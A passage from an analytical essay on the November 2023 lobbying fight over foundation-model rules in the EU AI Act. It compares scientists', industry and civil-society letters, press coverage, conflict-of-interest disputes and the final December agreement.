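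The table gives one explanation for the change. Both companies earn 5 million when nobody enforces the code and 8 million when a penalty makes them keep it, so a company can rationally ask for a law that would penalize it for breaking the code. OpenAI's request is consistent with the signatories' view that voluntary commitments fail partly because no company trusts the others to keep them.

OpenAI's call for regulation is equally consistent with less admirable motives. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just been through a series of embarrassing incidents. When it asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) suggested that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of its intention. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House argued that the leading companies wanted rules that would raise costs for smaller competitors.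 OpenAI answered that the rules should apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict open models. That would protect most small developers, but not one about to catch up with OpenAI.

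## How the appeals differed from industry and civil-society letters

Hardly any business association was asking for binding safety rules in November 2023. Most of those that wrote to the negotiators wanted lighter duties for foundation models than the Parliament or the Spanish presidency had proposed. Human rights groups, authors and data protection authorities also wrote, mostly on the scientists' side. They often supported the same clause for different reasons, and some wanted a much broader law than the scientists.

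### The executives' letter of June 2023

Industry had set out its main arguments in June, when more than 150 executives signed an open letter against the version of the Act that the Parliament had just adopted. According to Fortune, they included the chief executives of Renault and Siemens. The executives complained that the Parliament's version would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use, and would bring disproportionate costs and liability risks. They expected innovative companies to move abroad and investors to withdraw, leaving Europe less productive than the United States.

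The executives still wanted a law, but proposed that it state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body, which would adapt them to new risks in dialogue with business. According to heise online's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, they also hoped for a transatlantic framework with "a legally binding level playing field". Marcus and Stanford CRFM later suggested that experts adjust the threshold for the upper tier, a much smaller role than the executives had proposed for experts.

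Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, told Fortune that companies like Google had "an armada of lawyers" and that start-ups would suffer most. The executives' point about costs was therefore stronger for start-ups than for Renault or Siemens. Those two would presumably use other companies' models more often than train their own, so they also stood to gain from duties on developers.

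Lincoln Daily News reported that Yann LeCun also signed, whereas Hinton and Bengio had signed earlier letters calling for AI regulation. The three men shared a Turing Award, so both sides could cite its authority.

### What the business associations wanted in November

Table.Media's *Industry calls for new approach to foundation models* (2023), published on 17 November, reported that the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators against the two-tier approach. The German and French governments rejected the same approach in their non-paper a day later, but they had already blocked the talks a week before. BDI's general view was known from July, when BDI and BDA's *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023) described the Act as helping to decide Europe's role in a global technological race.

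On 23 November the European trade association DIGITALEUROPE and 32 national associations published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They wrote that only 8 per cent of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75 per cent by 2030, and asked the negotiators not to regulate young European developers "out of existence". They wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency, and to let companies agree among themselves how to divide responsibility.

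Digital Watch's *Tech giants and digital associations warn EU against overregulation of AI* lists Airbus, Apple, Google and SAP among the companies DIGITALEUROPE represents. An exemption for all foundation models would have helped Google as well as the young European companies that the association wanted to protect from regulation. The low rate of adoption is also ambiguous evidence, since companies may avoid AI because the rules are burdensome or because they cannot tell whether a model is safe to build on.

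The German digital association Bitkom signed that statement and issued its own, *Beim AI Act nicht vom risikobasierten Ansatz abweichen* (2023), on the same day. In it, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, called for thoroughness before speed, citing the EU's data protection regulation, which still caused legal uncertainty after five years. He thought the tiers were a mistake because a model's size does not measure its risk. He also thought a developer cannot foresee and fully prevent the effects of applications built on its model.

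Five days later, the German letter claimed that only developers can comprehensively address a model's risks, which is largely compatible with the earlier position. A developer may be the only company able to fix a model, but it cannot stop a hospital from using the resulting chatbot without a doctor's supervision.

On 27 November six technology associations, including CCIA and BSA, published a joint statement, DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023). They objected that the proposed criteria for "high-impact" models had no clear link to risk. They wanted any technical measure to follow a thorough review of the scientific consensus and consultation with industry, academics and civil society, but did not reject all criteria. The final trilogue was nine days away, so this would have been hard to do without delaying the Act or postponing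 the measure.

### Companies that wanted information from developers

The six associations also asked for a formal mechanism for developers to tell downstream companies about a model's capabilities and limits. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 chief executives and chairs of large industrial companies, had gone further on 24 November. It wrote to Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, that developers "should be obliged" to share information about the data they used and how they prepared it, the model's parameters and their evaluation tests.

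In the same letter, the forum opposed stricter obligations for foundation models because they would regulate a technology instead of the risk of an application. These positions can be reconciled, because the forum wanted developers to help other companies comply with the rules for applications but did not want a regulator to decide whether the model itself was safe enough. Still, this help would be a binding duty on developers, and the information about data goes beyond the non-paper's examples of model-card contents.

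The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2023), which called for a national AI safety institute in 2026, made the largest concession. It represented more than 400 small companies and start-ups, some of which trained foundation models and many more of which used them. In its statement of 30 November, it agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications, and still opposed tiers. But it supported "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for a clearly defined set of developers.

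The association did not write out the list or say which developers belonged to the set. It endorsed the idea, in the Commission's latest compromise, that developers should have obligations towards the companies that build on their models. It also objected to the negotiators' loose use of terms such as "model" and "system", "developer" and "provider". The wording mattered because a duty on the provider of a *system* might fall on the medical firm, while a duty on the provider of a *model* would fall on its supplier.

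The association's tone had changed since the summer. Before the executives' letter, it had accused the Parliament of "an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology", heise online reported. The letter itself, *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), lists Daniel Abbou as signing for the association.

Although the association opposed the tiers, its statement also contains an argument that weakens the case for an exemption. It warned that without good documentation, a company using a model for a high-risk purpose would face a liability risk it could not manage. The broader letter raised a similar concern about "liability magnets". Large developers could respond by promising to cover their customers' legal costs, but small European developers could not afford to do so and might lose customers to larger rivals. An exemption meant to help Mistral and Aleph Alpha could therefore have strengthened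 their American competitors.

### The split between large and small firms

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, differed most clearly from the other business groups. Shortly before the trilogue of 6 December, it welcomed the three governments' proposal for start-ups and medium-sized developers but wanted the law to cover large, dominant developers, arguing that they would otherwise pass responsibility for compliance to their customers. Its *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, whose date is uncertain, explained that many small companies depended on a handful of suppliers because they could not afford to train general-purpose models themselves.

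It called for those suppliers to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body, rather than the developer, would check whether a model met the law's requirements. The published passages of the scientists' joint letters contain no demand this specific.

The alliance also answered DIGITALEUROPE's complaint that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". It proposed thresholds for computing power, end users and business users, citing as a precedent the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Regulators could measure all three, at least roughly, but a dangerous model with few users would fall below the two user thresholds.

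Company size explains only part of the split. The European Round Table for Industry, which represented very large companies, wanted binding duties to share information, while the German AI Association, which represented small ones, leaned towards the governments' position. A company's place in the supply chain seems to have mattered at least as much, because companies that bought models had reason to want information that sellers had reason to limit. Associations that included both buyers and sellers, such as the German AI Association, took positions in between.

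### The AI4People letter

The letter of 26 November to Macron, Meloni and Scholz is easy to mistake for one of the scientists' letters because it also opposed self-regulation, appeared two days before the German letter, and had many professors among its signatories. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported on 29 November that "experts" had signed it, without naming any. A reader who had heard about Hinton and Bengio's letter the day before could easily have assumed it was the same one.

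The letter came from the AI4People Institute, an offshoot of the Brussels organisation Atomium. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, of Yale University, and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, the president of both organisations, signed first, and 16 others co-signed. Most were academics, with several specialists in law and ethics. Hinton, Bengio, Marcus and Russell did not sign. Raja Chatila signed both the letter and the op-ed that appeared in *Le Monde* the next day. Another co-signatory, Patrice Chazerand, was a former public affairs director at Digital Europe, which had just taken the opposite side.

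The signatories gave three reasons for approving the Act:

- Companies should not make their own rules. They may put profit before safety, and it was unclear who would monitor their codes. Careless companies would gain an advantage over those that invested in good codes. Companies would not know whether they might be fined later, legislators might have to add rules afterwards with less parliamentary debate, and a patchwork of standards would raise costs for everyone.
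- The EU would lose its lead in regulating AI. European citizens might then have to use products that followed American or Chinese rules and values.
- A lack of rules has costs of its own. The signatories named privacy violations, discrimination and threats to national security, and argued that only rich companies would succeed in an unregulated market.

The first reason is the best because it directly addresses the non-paper. The point about careless companies describes the same collective-action problem that makes voluntary codes fragile. The prediction of a patchwork is less certain. It would come true if each company wrote its own code, but the three governments had suggested that a governance body could help develop guidelines.

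The other two reasons are mostly arguments for having an AI Act at all, since much of what the signatories feared comes from applications, which the non-paper would have left under binding rules. In the second reason, the signatories also confused leadership in writing rules with leadership in industry. The EU could achieve the first while its companies fell further behind, which was what the three governments were worried about.

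The signatories confusingly asked for approval of the Act "in its original form", although the Commission's original proposal had no rules for foundation models. The accompanying statement, AI4People Institute's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), clarifies that the institute "entirely" defended the Parliament's proposal. The institute therefore wanted duties for every developer, while the signatories of the broader letter wanted them for fewer than 20.

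### Human rights, copyright and personal data

Amnesty International's *France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* contains very little about foundation models. Agnès Callamard, the organisation's secretary general, was mainly concerned about governments using AI for surveillance, policing, welfare decisions and border control. She wanted an end to mass surveillance technologies such as facial recognition. She also accused technology companies of presenting innovation and regulation as opposites to avoid accountability.

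Callamard had good reason to oppose the three governments even though the non-paper left such uses regulated, because the whole Act might fail if the dispute dragged on. But a deal that banned facial recognition and left out foundation models would have met more of her demands than one that covered foundation models without banning facial recognition. The scientists would have got more of what they asked for from the second deal.

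The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, had argued for broad duties since April 2023, before the Parliament adopted Article 28b. Its brief with researchers from other organisations, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argued that:

- the Act should cover many kinds of general-purpose AI, and not only chatbots;
- such models carry inherent risks that application makers cannot effectively reduce;
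- the law should apply throughout a product's life, including the developer's choice of data;
- developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer;
- the law should not endorse narrow tests that companies could treat as a box-ticking exercise.

The second point is nearly the same as the argument in the German letter, seven months earlier. In the fourth, the researchers opposed the Council's exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses. Under that exemption, a developer could write "not for medical use" into its terms, and a medical firm that used the model anyway would bear the whole responsibility.

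The Mozilla Foundation, whose Maximilian Gahntz had worked on the brief, repeated the demand about disclaimers in a letter to the Parliament's lead negotiators. It put the technical argument more carefully than the scientists did, writing that *some* risks can best, "or only", be addressed by developers, while others depend on how people use the model. It also criticized the Parliament's text, noting that developers often create the benchmarks for their own models and that the text required independent experts without defining independence, so a developer might have met the requirement by hiring a friendly consultant. The same criticism applies to the demand in *Le Monde* for independent tests.

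Authors had a more immediate grievance. On 24 November Netzwerk Autorenrechte, an alliance of 15 organisations representing authors and translators in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, published *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation* (2023). The alliance addressed the letter to Scholz, Macron, Meloni and the German ministers for economic affairs and digital policy, accusing developers of training models on books and personal data without permission and then using those models to threaten the jobs of the people who wrote the books. It wanted binding duties on transparency and liability, and also warned of disinformation, discrimination and climate damage. At least 4,265 people supported the letter as an online petition.

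The technology associations answered that copyright law already dealt with the matter. Under Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive, companies may analyse works automatically unless the rights holders opt out. DOT Europe and its allies added that nobody had assessed the impact of new copyright duties in the AI Act. That complaint about procedure was reasonable, but a novelist who cannot find out what a model was trained on will find it hard to enforce an opt-out. The German AI Association came closest to a compromise, as it would have accepted copyright provisions that only made developers show that they complied with existing law.

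On 29 November the DSK (2023), the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, called for clear responsibilities along the chain from developer to user. It argued that this was the only way to protect people whose data AI processes, and that legal uncertainty would hurt small companies in particular. Table.Media reported that the authorities opposed taking foundation models out of the Act. They were independent regulators rather than campaigners, and publicly contradicted the German government a day after the scientists had written to it.

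### The letters compared on five points

The table leaves out BDI and MEDEF, whose known demand was to reject the two tiers.

| Text | Harm feared | Who should bear the duty | Models covered | Remedy | Authority claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientists' joint letters | Severe risks in the model; failures across many products; liability for users | Developers, alongside downstream companies | High-impact models (broader letter); foundation models, without a stated threshold (German letter) | Binding law | Scientific expertise |
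| DIGITALEUROPE | Loss of young European developers; compliance costs | Whoever the companies agree on | All, with no upper tier | Transparency standards | 33 industry associations |
| Bitkom | Companies and experts leaving Europe | Mainly makers of applications | All, with no tiers | Regulated self-regulation | The German digital industry |
| European Round Table for Industry | Lost competitiveness | Makers of applications, with information from developers | All | Compulsory information sharing | 60 leaders of large companies |
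| DOT Europe | Unclear and duplicated rules | Shared along the chain | No upper tier without scientific criteria | Formal information sharing; rules written jointly with industry | Six technology associations |
| German AI Association | High costs; loss of trade secrets; unmanageable liability | Mainly makers of applications; some duties for developers | Those of a defined set of developers | A defined list of minimum duties | More than 400 AI companies |
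| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Large developers shifting compliance to small firms | Large, dominant developers | Very large models | Third-party assessment | 45,000 small and medium-sized firms |
| AI4People Institute | Profit before safety; lost rights; lost EU leadership | Developers | All | The Parliament's text | Academics; its earlier role in EU policy on AI ethics |
| Amnesty International | Surveillance and discrimination | States and technology companies | Not specified | A binding Act that protects human rights | Human rights work |
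| AI Now Institute | Harms that already exist and that users cannot remove | Developers, throughout a product's life | All general-purpose AI | Duties that no disclaimer can remove | AI researchers and over 50 signatories |
| Mozilla Foundation | Risks to rights and safety | The whole chain, starting with developers | All, with proportionate duties for open source | An improved version of the Parliament's text | A public-interest voice in technology |
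| Netzwerk Autorenrechte | Unlawful use of works; lost jobs; disinformation | Developers | Generative models | Binding transparency and liability | 15 authors' and translators' organisations |
| DSK | Weaker data protection; legal uncertainty | Manufacturers and operators | Foundation models included | Clear legal responsibilities | Data protection authorities |

Both sides had fewer independent voices than letters. Bitkom appears twice, once alone and once with DIGITALEUROPE. Chatila signed two of the appeals for regulation, and Gahntz worked on both the AI Now brief and Mozilla's position. Large membership figures are also weak evidence of what the members thought, since none of the associations reported asking them.

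### The same clause for different reasons

Almost everyone wanted developers to disclose something about their models. The scientists thought disclosure would make products safer, the industrial companies needed the information to comply with the Act, and writers hoped to find out who had used their books. Stanford CRFM saw transparency as common ground even among the Parliament, the Spanish presidency and the three dissenting governments.

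But these groups disagreed about who should receive the information. Suppose a developer gives the medical firm a confidential file describing its training data. The firm could then assess whether the model suits its patients, which would satisfy the European Round Table for Industry. The developer would also keep its trade secrets from competitors, which the German AI Association wanted. But a novelist whose books are in the data would learn nothing. Stanford CRFM wanted developers to publish their data sources on their websites, which would help the novelist but might expose the developer to lawsuits.

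Industry and civil-society groups also disagreed about whether contracts or the law should divide responsibility between companies. DIGITALEUROPE's proposal to let companies settle this themselves would work well between Siemens and a large developer, each with its own lawyers. A ten-person firm with little bargaining power might have to accept the kind of disclaimer that the AI Now Institute and Mozilla wanted to forbid. The published passages of the scientists' letters do not mention disclaimers. A law that met the scientists' demand for developer duties might still have let developers use disclaimers to avoid those duties.

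### A narrow rule or a broad one

Supporters of regulation disagreed most sharply about small developers. Signatories of the broader letter and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted to regulate only the most powerful or dominant developers. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, was quoted by Stanford CRFM as defending tiered rules because they would let competitors to the major companies emerge "without onerous restrictions". The AI Now Institute, Mozilla and AI4People wanted all developers to have duties. Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, even hoped that the EU would regulate general-purpose models as "high risk", according to the Mozilla Foundation.

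If a start-up with a few thousand customers trained a model on pirated novels, a narrow rule would not cover it, and the novelists would gain nothing. A rule for everyone would make the start-up disclose its data, but Article 28b would also require a quality management system and independent experts, which could put an honest competitor of the same size out of business. The scientists' demand fits this case poorly because they were mainly worried about models that many other products depend on.

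Developers of open models also had reason to fear the broad version. In LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, research institutions and companies warned that the planned duties could stifle open-source research, which they considered essential for safety. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, published a coalition's request to tailor Article 28b to different ways of developing and releasing a model. Mozilla wanted both broad coverage and proportionate duties for open-source developers, which are compatible as long as those developers still have some duties.

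Stanford CRFM's two tiers would have resolved some of these differences. Every commercial developer would have published a summary of its data, and only those with a large impact on society would have needed outside audits. Students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups could have been exempt. The authors would have received much of the information they wanted, and honest start-ups would have avoided the most expensive duties. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance might still have objected, because it wanted small developers to be fully exempt.

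Some supporters of regulation, including the AI4People Institute and the Future of Life Institute, overlooked that difference when they cited the alliance and its 45,000 firms as an ally. The alliance did oppose exempting Google or OpenAI. But it was closer to the three governments on the Parliament's full list of duties for every developer, which the AI4People Institute defended.

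## How the press and the negotiators responded

Some of the most prominent people in AI signed the two joint letters, but most of the known news coverage comes from specialist publications. One reported the letters as a warning about safety, another as a case of corporate influence, and a third as a falling-out between famous scientists.

### The coverage and its frames

The Dutch trade publication Computable published the most straightforward news report. It presented the German letter as an urgent appeal from leading scientists to one government, and covered the danger to the public and the costs for small companies. It also reported that smaller countries such as the Netherlands wanted proportionate duties for developers, so the three governments did not speak for the whole Council.

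In a 5 December argument about corporate influence, Bareis cited the letter as part of the outcry against the non-paper. He attributed it to "AI experts" and did not mention that Hinton or Bengio had signed.

The Innovator quoted much more of both letters, but introduced the subject as a split in the AI community between Yann LeCun and the two men who had shared the Turing Award with him. Lincoln Daily News had already contrasted the three "godfathers of AI" in June, when LeCun signed the executives' letter. This contrast makes the dispute easy to follow, but readers cannot tell from it who is right. It also suggests a disagreement about the science, when much of the argument was about which companies should have which duties.

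Opponents of the rules had more prominent platforms. According to The Innovator, *Les Echos*, the *Financial Times*, *Handelsblatt*, *NZZ* and *TechCrunch* ran an op-ed by Cédric O, LeCun and more than 150 others, which was apparently the executives' letter. The scientists' side's only known piece in a national newspaper was the op-ed in *Le Monde*.

It is unclear how widely German and Italian newspapers reported the joint letters, so the short list above does not show that the German letter went unnoticed in Berlin. German journalists did hear from academics on 7 December, when the Science Media Center (2023), a German organisation that connects journalists with researchers, held a press briefing on the Act with Philipp Hacker and Sandra Wachter of Oxford University.

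### The AI4People letter and the YouGov poll

The AI4People letter reached a more general audience through Euronews, where Davies covered it on 29 November, the day after the German letter came out. Her report included the results of a poll YouGov published the same day for the campaign group Control AI, but did not mention the scientists' letters.

More than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models. Over 80 per cent wanted the companies that create AI models to be liable for damage, rather than users and the small businesses that distribute or deploy the models. Davies reported a sample of 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which could mean 1,000 in total or 1,000 in each country. Even with 250 people per country, the margin of error for one country would be about six percentage points, too small to overturn such large majorities.

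The wording of the questions matters more, and Davies did not reproduce it. Few respondents can have known what a foundation model was, so their answers must have depended on how YouGov explained it. If the question about liability offered "shifting the blame" to small businesses as the alternative, it favored the answer that Control AI wanted. Liability for damage also differs from the pre-release duties that the negotiators were arguing about. The poll is decent evidence that voters in the three countries did not share their governments' sympathy for developers, but it does little to show that they wanted any particular rule.

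### Cédric O and the quarrel over motives

Much of the public argument was about people's motives, above all those of Cédric O, who was French secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. Eleven months after leaving office, he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a French parliamentary inquiry hearing. He advised the company on public affairs throughout the dispute, until February 2024.

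On 26 November 2023 Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued with O on X. Meyer reported that Tegmark wrote that "former officeholders should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio". Meyer did not include O's reply, but O answered a similar criticism under oath in May 2026, when he told the inquiry that his positions had not changed at all and that the provisions he objected to had entered the Act in September 2023, long after he left office.

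Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, had accused O of reversing his views. It quoted him as saying in 2022, while he was secretary of state, that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with a different framework from the United States. This does not quite prove a reversal, because someone can want strict rules for applications and none for models. O told the inquiry that he regretted the postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk AI, although those duties would burden his new company, which makes educational products.

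But his dates are wrong. The executives' letter, which O had helped initiate, attacked the Parliament's rules for foundation models in June 2023, and the French presidency had proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022, O's last month in office. He may have been thinking of the tiers based on computing power, which came up in the autumn of 2023 and which he criticised at length in the hearing.

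According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's ethics authority for public officials had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies. His shares in Mistral had reportedly earned him €23 million. The group cited no ruling that he had broken either restriction.

Catherine Morin-Desailly, a French senator, raised O's membership of the government's AI committee on 20 December 2023 (Sénat, 2023). Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, replied that the authority was responsible for ensuring that former ministers had no conflicts of interest, but he did not say what its check had found. He also denied that France had become a spokesman for private interests, PYMNTS reported.

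O's shares matter because governments had to take some of his arguments on trust, such as his warning that the Act could "kill" Mistral. Although the shares do not make his arguments wrong, an official who could not see the company's accounts would want to know how much money O stood to lose.

### Who met whom

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of the Parliament had reported 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds with industry. In March 2024 the group put the corporate share of high-level Commission meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in its earlier count, which presumably covered only part of the year.

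The same group reported that between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs. Jonas Andrulis, the company's founder, attended a cabinet retreat. The campaign group LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued that the law should cover applications rather than models, and this became the German government's position.

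Meetings are evidence of access, but not necessarily of influence. Habeck had his own reasons to want a German AI industry and might have taken the same position without being asked. The most direct evidence of influence is a boast by Stanislas Polu, the founder of the French AI company Dust. After a dinner with Macron that Mistral also attended, Polu wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce something based on it the next. The passage that Corporate Europe Observatory quoted does not include what he had said.

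The single meeting with academics is the most telling figure for the scientists. Some researchers may have reached the Commission through civil-society groups, whose meetings would not be counted as meetings with academics. Still, the scientists had few appointments, so they had more need of open letters than companies that met the Commission regularly.

The lobbying dispute grew after Microsoft announced in February 2024 that it would invest €15 million in Mistral. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Luca Bertuzzi wrote that many people involved in the Act had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral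 had been a front for Microsoft. A spokesperson told Euronews that the investment was small, that Mistral would remain independent and that France had not favoured the company in the negotiations.

The overlap between the talks does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying, as Mistral had good reasons of its own to oppose the rules. But the deal weakened the argument that exempting models would protect Europe's independence, because the company at the centre of that argument was about to train and distribute its models on an American company's servers.

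Supporters of regulation also had organisations, budgets and interests, which received less scrutiny. Corporate Europe Observatory counted civil-society groups' meetings but did not examine who funded the groups, and Control AI sponsored a poll that supported its own campaign. Anyone who discounts O's opinion because of his shares should also ask who funded the other side. The answer would probably matter less, because a campaign group does not usually gain €23 million if it wins, but donors can still influence which dangers a group talks about.

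*Byte by byte* criticised the focus on existential risk, a theme that some of the scientists had made prominent elsewhere. It argued that this focus had given large technology companies political access.

### The dispute over a late addition

After the December agreement, LeCun complained in a post that the rules on foundation models had been "Added late in the text". Marcus called this a flagrant lie in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*. He wrote that the French government had made the first mention of such models in mid-May 2022.

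The date mattered because if legislators added the rules at the last minute, they had little time to study the effects. The technology associations made the same complaint about copyright.

Both men had reasonable arguments, because they were referring to different additions to the drafts. General-purpose AI had been in the drafts since 2021, even earlier than Marcus claimed, and the French text of 2022 introduced duties for its developers. But duties on the model itself, whatever its use, first appeared in the Parliament's text, 26 months after the Commission's proposal and six months before the agreement.

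LeCun's word "late" is fair for the kind of rule he most disliked, but misleading for the general idea that developers should have duties. Marcus did not show that LeCun was lying, which would require LeCun to have known that the word was misleading.

### The negotiators before the final trilogue

The Parliament rejected the non-paper within days. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, wrote in the week of 20 November that the Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Meyer reported that Voss thought even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which was what the Parliament was asking for. Voss had opposed classifying chatbots such as ChatGPT as high-risk in the spring, so the resistance extended beyond members who wanted the strictest possible law.

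Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the Parliament's negotiations. Tudorache had told Le Monde (2023) in October that social networks had shown voluntary commitments were not enough. He added that large companies had an interest in focusing the conversation on distant, existential risks to draw attention away from more immediate problems. He therefore already agreed with the German letter's warning about self-regulation, though he might have been less receptive to a letter about human extinction.

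Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the internal market, also opposed his own government's position. HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), a post on a technology company's blog, reported that he criticised French AI companies that wanted to weaken the Act in a speech to start-ups and investors in Marseille in late November. A company blog is a poor source for a commissioner's views, but the report is consistent with the Commission's attempts to save the tiers.

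The Commission's compromise text of 19 November became the basis for further talks, according to Taylor Wessing. Its drafters used the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models". Member states planned to discuss the deadlock on 23 November, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* announced, but the dispute continued.

At the technical meeting on 27 November, the Parliament's negotiators moved a long way from Article 28b. Agence Europe reported that they were open to a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic obligations, such as giving other companies the technical information they needed to comply. Models with systemic risks would be subject to binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. A future AI Office could examine a model and its documentation, and the criteria for distinguishing between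 models could change as technology developed. Models used in basic research might be exempt.

The Spanish presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. It had itself proposed the tiers in October, but it was negotiating for all the member states and could not offer what three of the largest had rejected. The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a revised mandate on foundation models on Friday 1 December, three days after the German letter.

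Of the German ministries, Habeck's had the clearest public position. After the October meeting with France and Italy, he called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", a phrase vague enough to cover either a code of conduct or light binding duties. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* said he sounded like a spokesman for the technology industry.

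None of these statements by negotiators and ministers mentions the scientists' letters. That is weak evidence that they ignored the letters, because Voss, Tudorache, Habeck and the negotiators at the technical meeting all spoke before 28 November. The broader letter may have been released by 27 November. Agence Europe's report from that day described reactions from Amnesty International and the six technology associations, but not from the scientists.

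### The agreement

The final trilogue began on 6 December. When the Science Media Center opened its briefing the next day, the negotiators were still in session and had postponed their press conference several times. The media were already reporting a deal on foundation models, the issue that had nearly blocked the Act, but it was still unclear whether the law would ban facial recognition.

The negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. The deal imposed some transparency duties on all developers and heavier ones on those whose models passed a threshold of computing power.

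Both camps welcomed parts of the deal. Marcus described "much rejoicing" and a hard-won compromise. Arthur Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was perfectly manageable for Mistral, and Andrulis thought that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory also thought the late changes favoured developers, so it called the deal a major victory for Big Tech. The companies' satisfaction suggests that the scientists had not won outright.

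Officials still had to turn the political agreement into legal text, which the member states' ambassadors approved unanimously on 2 February 2024. KIRA, the Berlin think tank, had urged the German government to vote for it, which suggests that some supporters were unsure until late in the process how Germany would vote.

### Whether the letters mattered

The best argument for the letters' influence is the order of events. On 27 November the Council's presidency would not go beyond codes of conduct. The German letter came out on 28 November, and by 8 December the Council had accepted binding duties.

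The Council's voting rules also made Germany a sensible target. To block a law of this kind, at least four member states that together have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population must oppose it or abstain. Germany, France and Italy had about 47 per cent and needed one more country. France and Italy alone had about 28 per cent, and would have needed at least two more countries with at least 7 per cent between them. The letter could therefore have broken the deadlock by persuading the German government alone.

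But the signatories wrote when they did because a decision was due. A letter published just before a deadline will be followed by a decision whether or not anyone reads it, so the order of events supports the letters' influence only slightly. Several other pressures pushed in the same direction:

- No law could pass without the Parliament, which had rejected the non-paper, so the three governments could get their exemption only by risking the whole Act.
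- The Spanish presidency had wanted tiers since October and needed only permission to return to them. It also wanted to finish before its term ended in December.
- The Commission's compromise had kept two tiers alive since 19 November.
- Governments wanted wide exceptions for the police and national security. In a negotiation that covered both subjects, they may have given way on models to get more of what they wanted on policing.

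The outlines of the deal were also visible before the German letter. By 27 November the Parliament was offering light duties for all models and heavier ones for a few, with criteria that could change. Marcus proposed adjustable criteria a day later, but he may have been repeating an idea already circulating in Brussels, so the similarity is not evidence that the negotiators got it from him. Nor is there evidence of influence in the word "systemic", which both the signatories of the broader letter and the Parliament's negotiators used for the risks of foundation models. EU law had already used "systemic risks" for very large online platforms in 2022.

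O, an opponent of the rules, has credited a different letter with much more influence. He told the French inquiry in 2026 that the Commission "woke up" and decided to regulate large models after "Elon Musk's letter" on the systemic risks of AI. He presumably meant the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, which Bengio, Russell and Marcus had also signed. Although O had no reason to flatter the signatories, he had an interest in making the rules look like a panicked reaction, and his account leaves out the roles of the French presidency and the Parliament. At most, it suggests that open letters helped put the subject on the agenda in spring 2023, when opinions were less fixed than in November.

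The November letters may still have had a smaller effect. The Parliament had to give up most of Article 28b, and Bengio's view that an imperfect compromise was far better than none could have helped its members justify the concession. The letters, along with the data protection authorities' statement and the authors' petition, could also have made the German position harder to defend politically. Either effect would be modest and almost impossible to separate from everyone else's influence.

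Better evidence could exist in a few places:

- The German government's instructions to its ambassador for the meeting on 1 December and for the final trilogue, compared with the earlier ones. A change of position with a reference to the letter would be strong evidence. A change that officials had already drafted before 28 November would count heavily against it.
- Records of the ambassadors' meetings that show which of the three governments gave way first. If France or Italy moved before Germany, the German letter probably was not the cause.
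- Internal notes or correspondence from the chancellery and the ministries for economic and digital affairs. LobbyControl has already obtained Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers, so comparable records about the letter may be within reach.
- Testimony from officials who opposed the rules and had no wish to give the scientists credit.

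## How the adopted law answers the appeals' demands

In December 2023, negotiators agreed to include duties for foundation model developers in the AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Articles 51 to 56 cover these models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. The appeals did not all ask for the same rules, so the Act can meet one appeal's demands but not another's.

### Binding duties on developers: met

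Article 53 applies to every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* contains four main duties:
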